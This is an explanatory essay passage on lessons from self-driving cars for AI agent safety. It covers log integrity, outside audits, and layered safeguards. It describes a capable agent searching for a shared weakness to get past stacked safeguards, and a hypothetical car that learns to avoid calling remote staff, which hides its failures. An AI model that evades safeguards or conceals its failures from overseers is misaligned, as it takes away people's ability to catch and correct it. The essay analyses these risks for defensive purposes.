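Driving more miles mainly helps with competence. It provides rare scenes to learn from and exposes priorities that often conflict, but it can't reveal a goal the system never has a chance to act on. How well retraining on past failures works also depends on the type of failure, because someone first has to recognise the behaviour as wrong.

Making the system more capable can reduce one kind of harm and worsen another. Jha and colleagues point out that concerns about an AI takeover are necessarily concerns about competence, while some social harms come from incompetence, such as a language model repeating misinformation from its training data. They see this as a source of tension between research programs that are all called alignment.

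Incident reports help with both types of failure, provided they show how the software reached its decision as well as what damage it did. For an AI agent, that requires a complete log of its reasoning and actions, stored where the agent can't edit it.

Outside checks also work without a prior diagnosis. Teoh and colleagues tested Waymo's crash rate without needing to know why its cars crashed, and the researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents before anyone had agreed whether the instructions or the models were at fault. Restrictions such as keeping cars off flooded roads or cutting an agent's internet access also work whatever the fault, as long as they hold.

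Layered defences fall somewhere in between. OpenAI cites autonomous vehicles, along with aerospace and nuclear power, as a model for stacking safeguards so that an incident happens only if all of them fail. Suppose there are three safeguards, each of which misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If their misses are independent, all three fail together once in a million dangerous actions:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

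If a shared weakness also defeats all three layers at once in 1 dangerous action out of 1,000, the combined failure rate rises to about 1,001 in a million. A car that misreads the road runs into that weakness only by chance, but an agent trying to get past the safeguards may look for it and, once it finds a way through, can use it every time. The same three layers can therefore be excellent protection against incompetence but poor protection against a capable system with a wrong goal.

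### Cars with more learned objectives

The contrast between cars and AI agents depends on how companies build cars today, and it could weaken. As developers rely on training for more of the driving, cars will have more learned priorities. Training could also start to reward results over periods much longer than a few seconds.

Suppose a company trained its cars on the outcome of a whole working day, with points for completed trips and a deduction for every call to remote staff. The deduction would be meant to encourage the software to handle more situations by itself. The software might instead learn to call less often when it was unsure, including at stopped school buses. It would then have learned a goal of avoiding calls, and its failures would be harder to notice, because engineers find out what their cars can't handle partly through calls for help. Miles driven by such cars would be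 better evidence about learned objectives than Waymo's miles are now, but the company would have less reason to trust a record with few reported problems.
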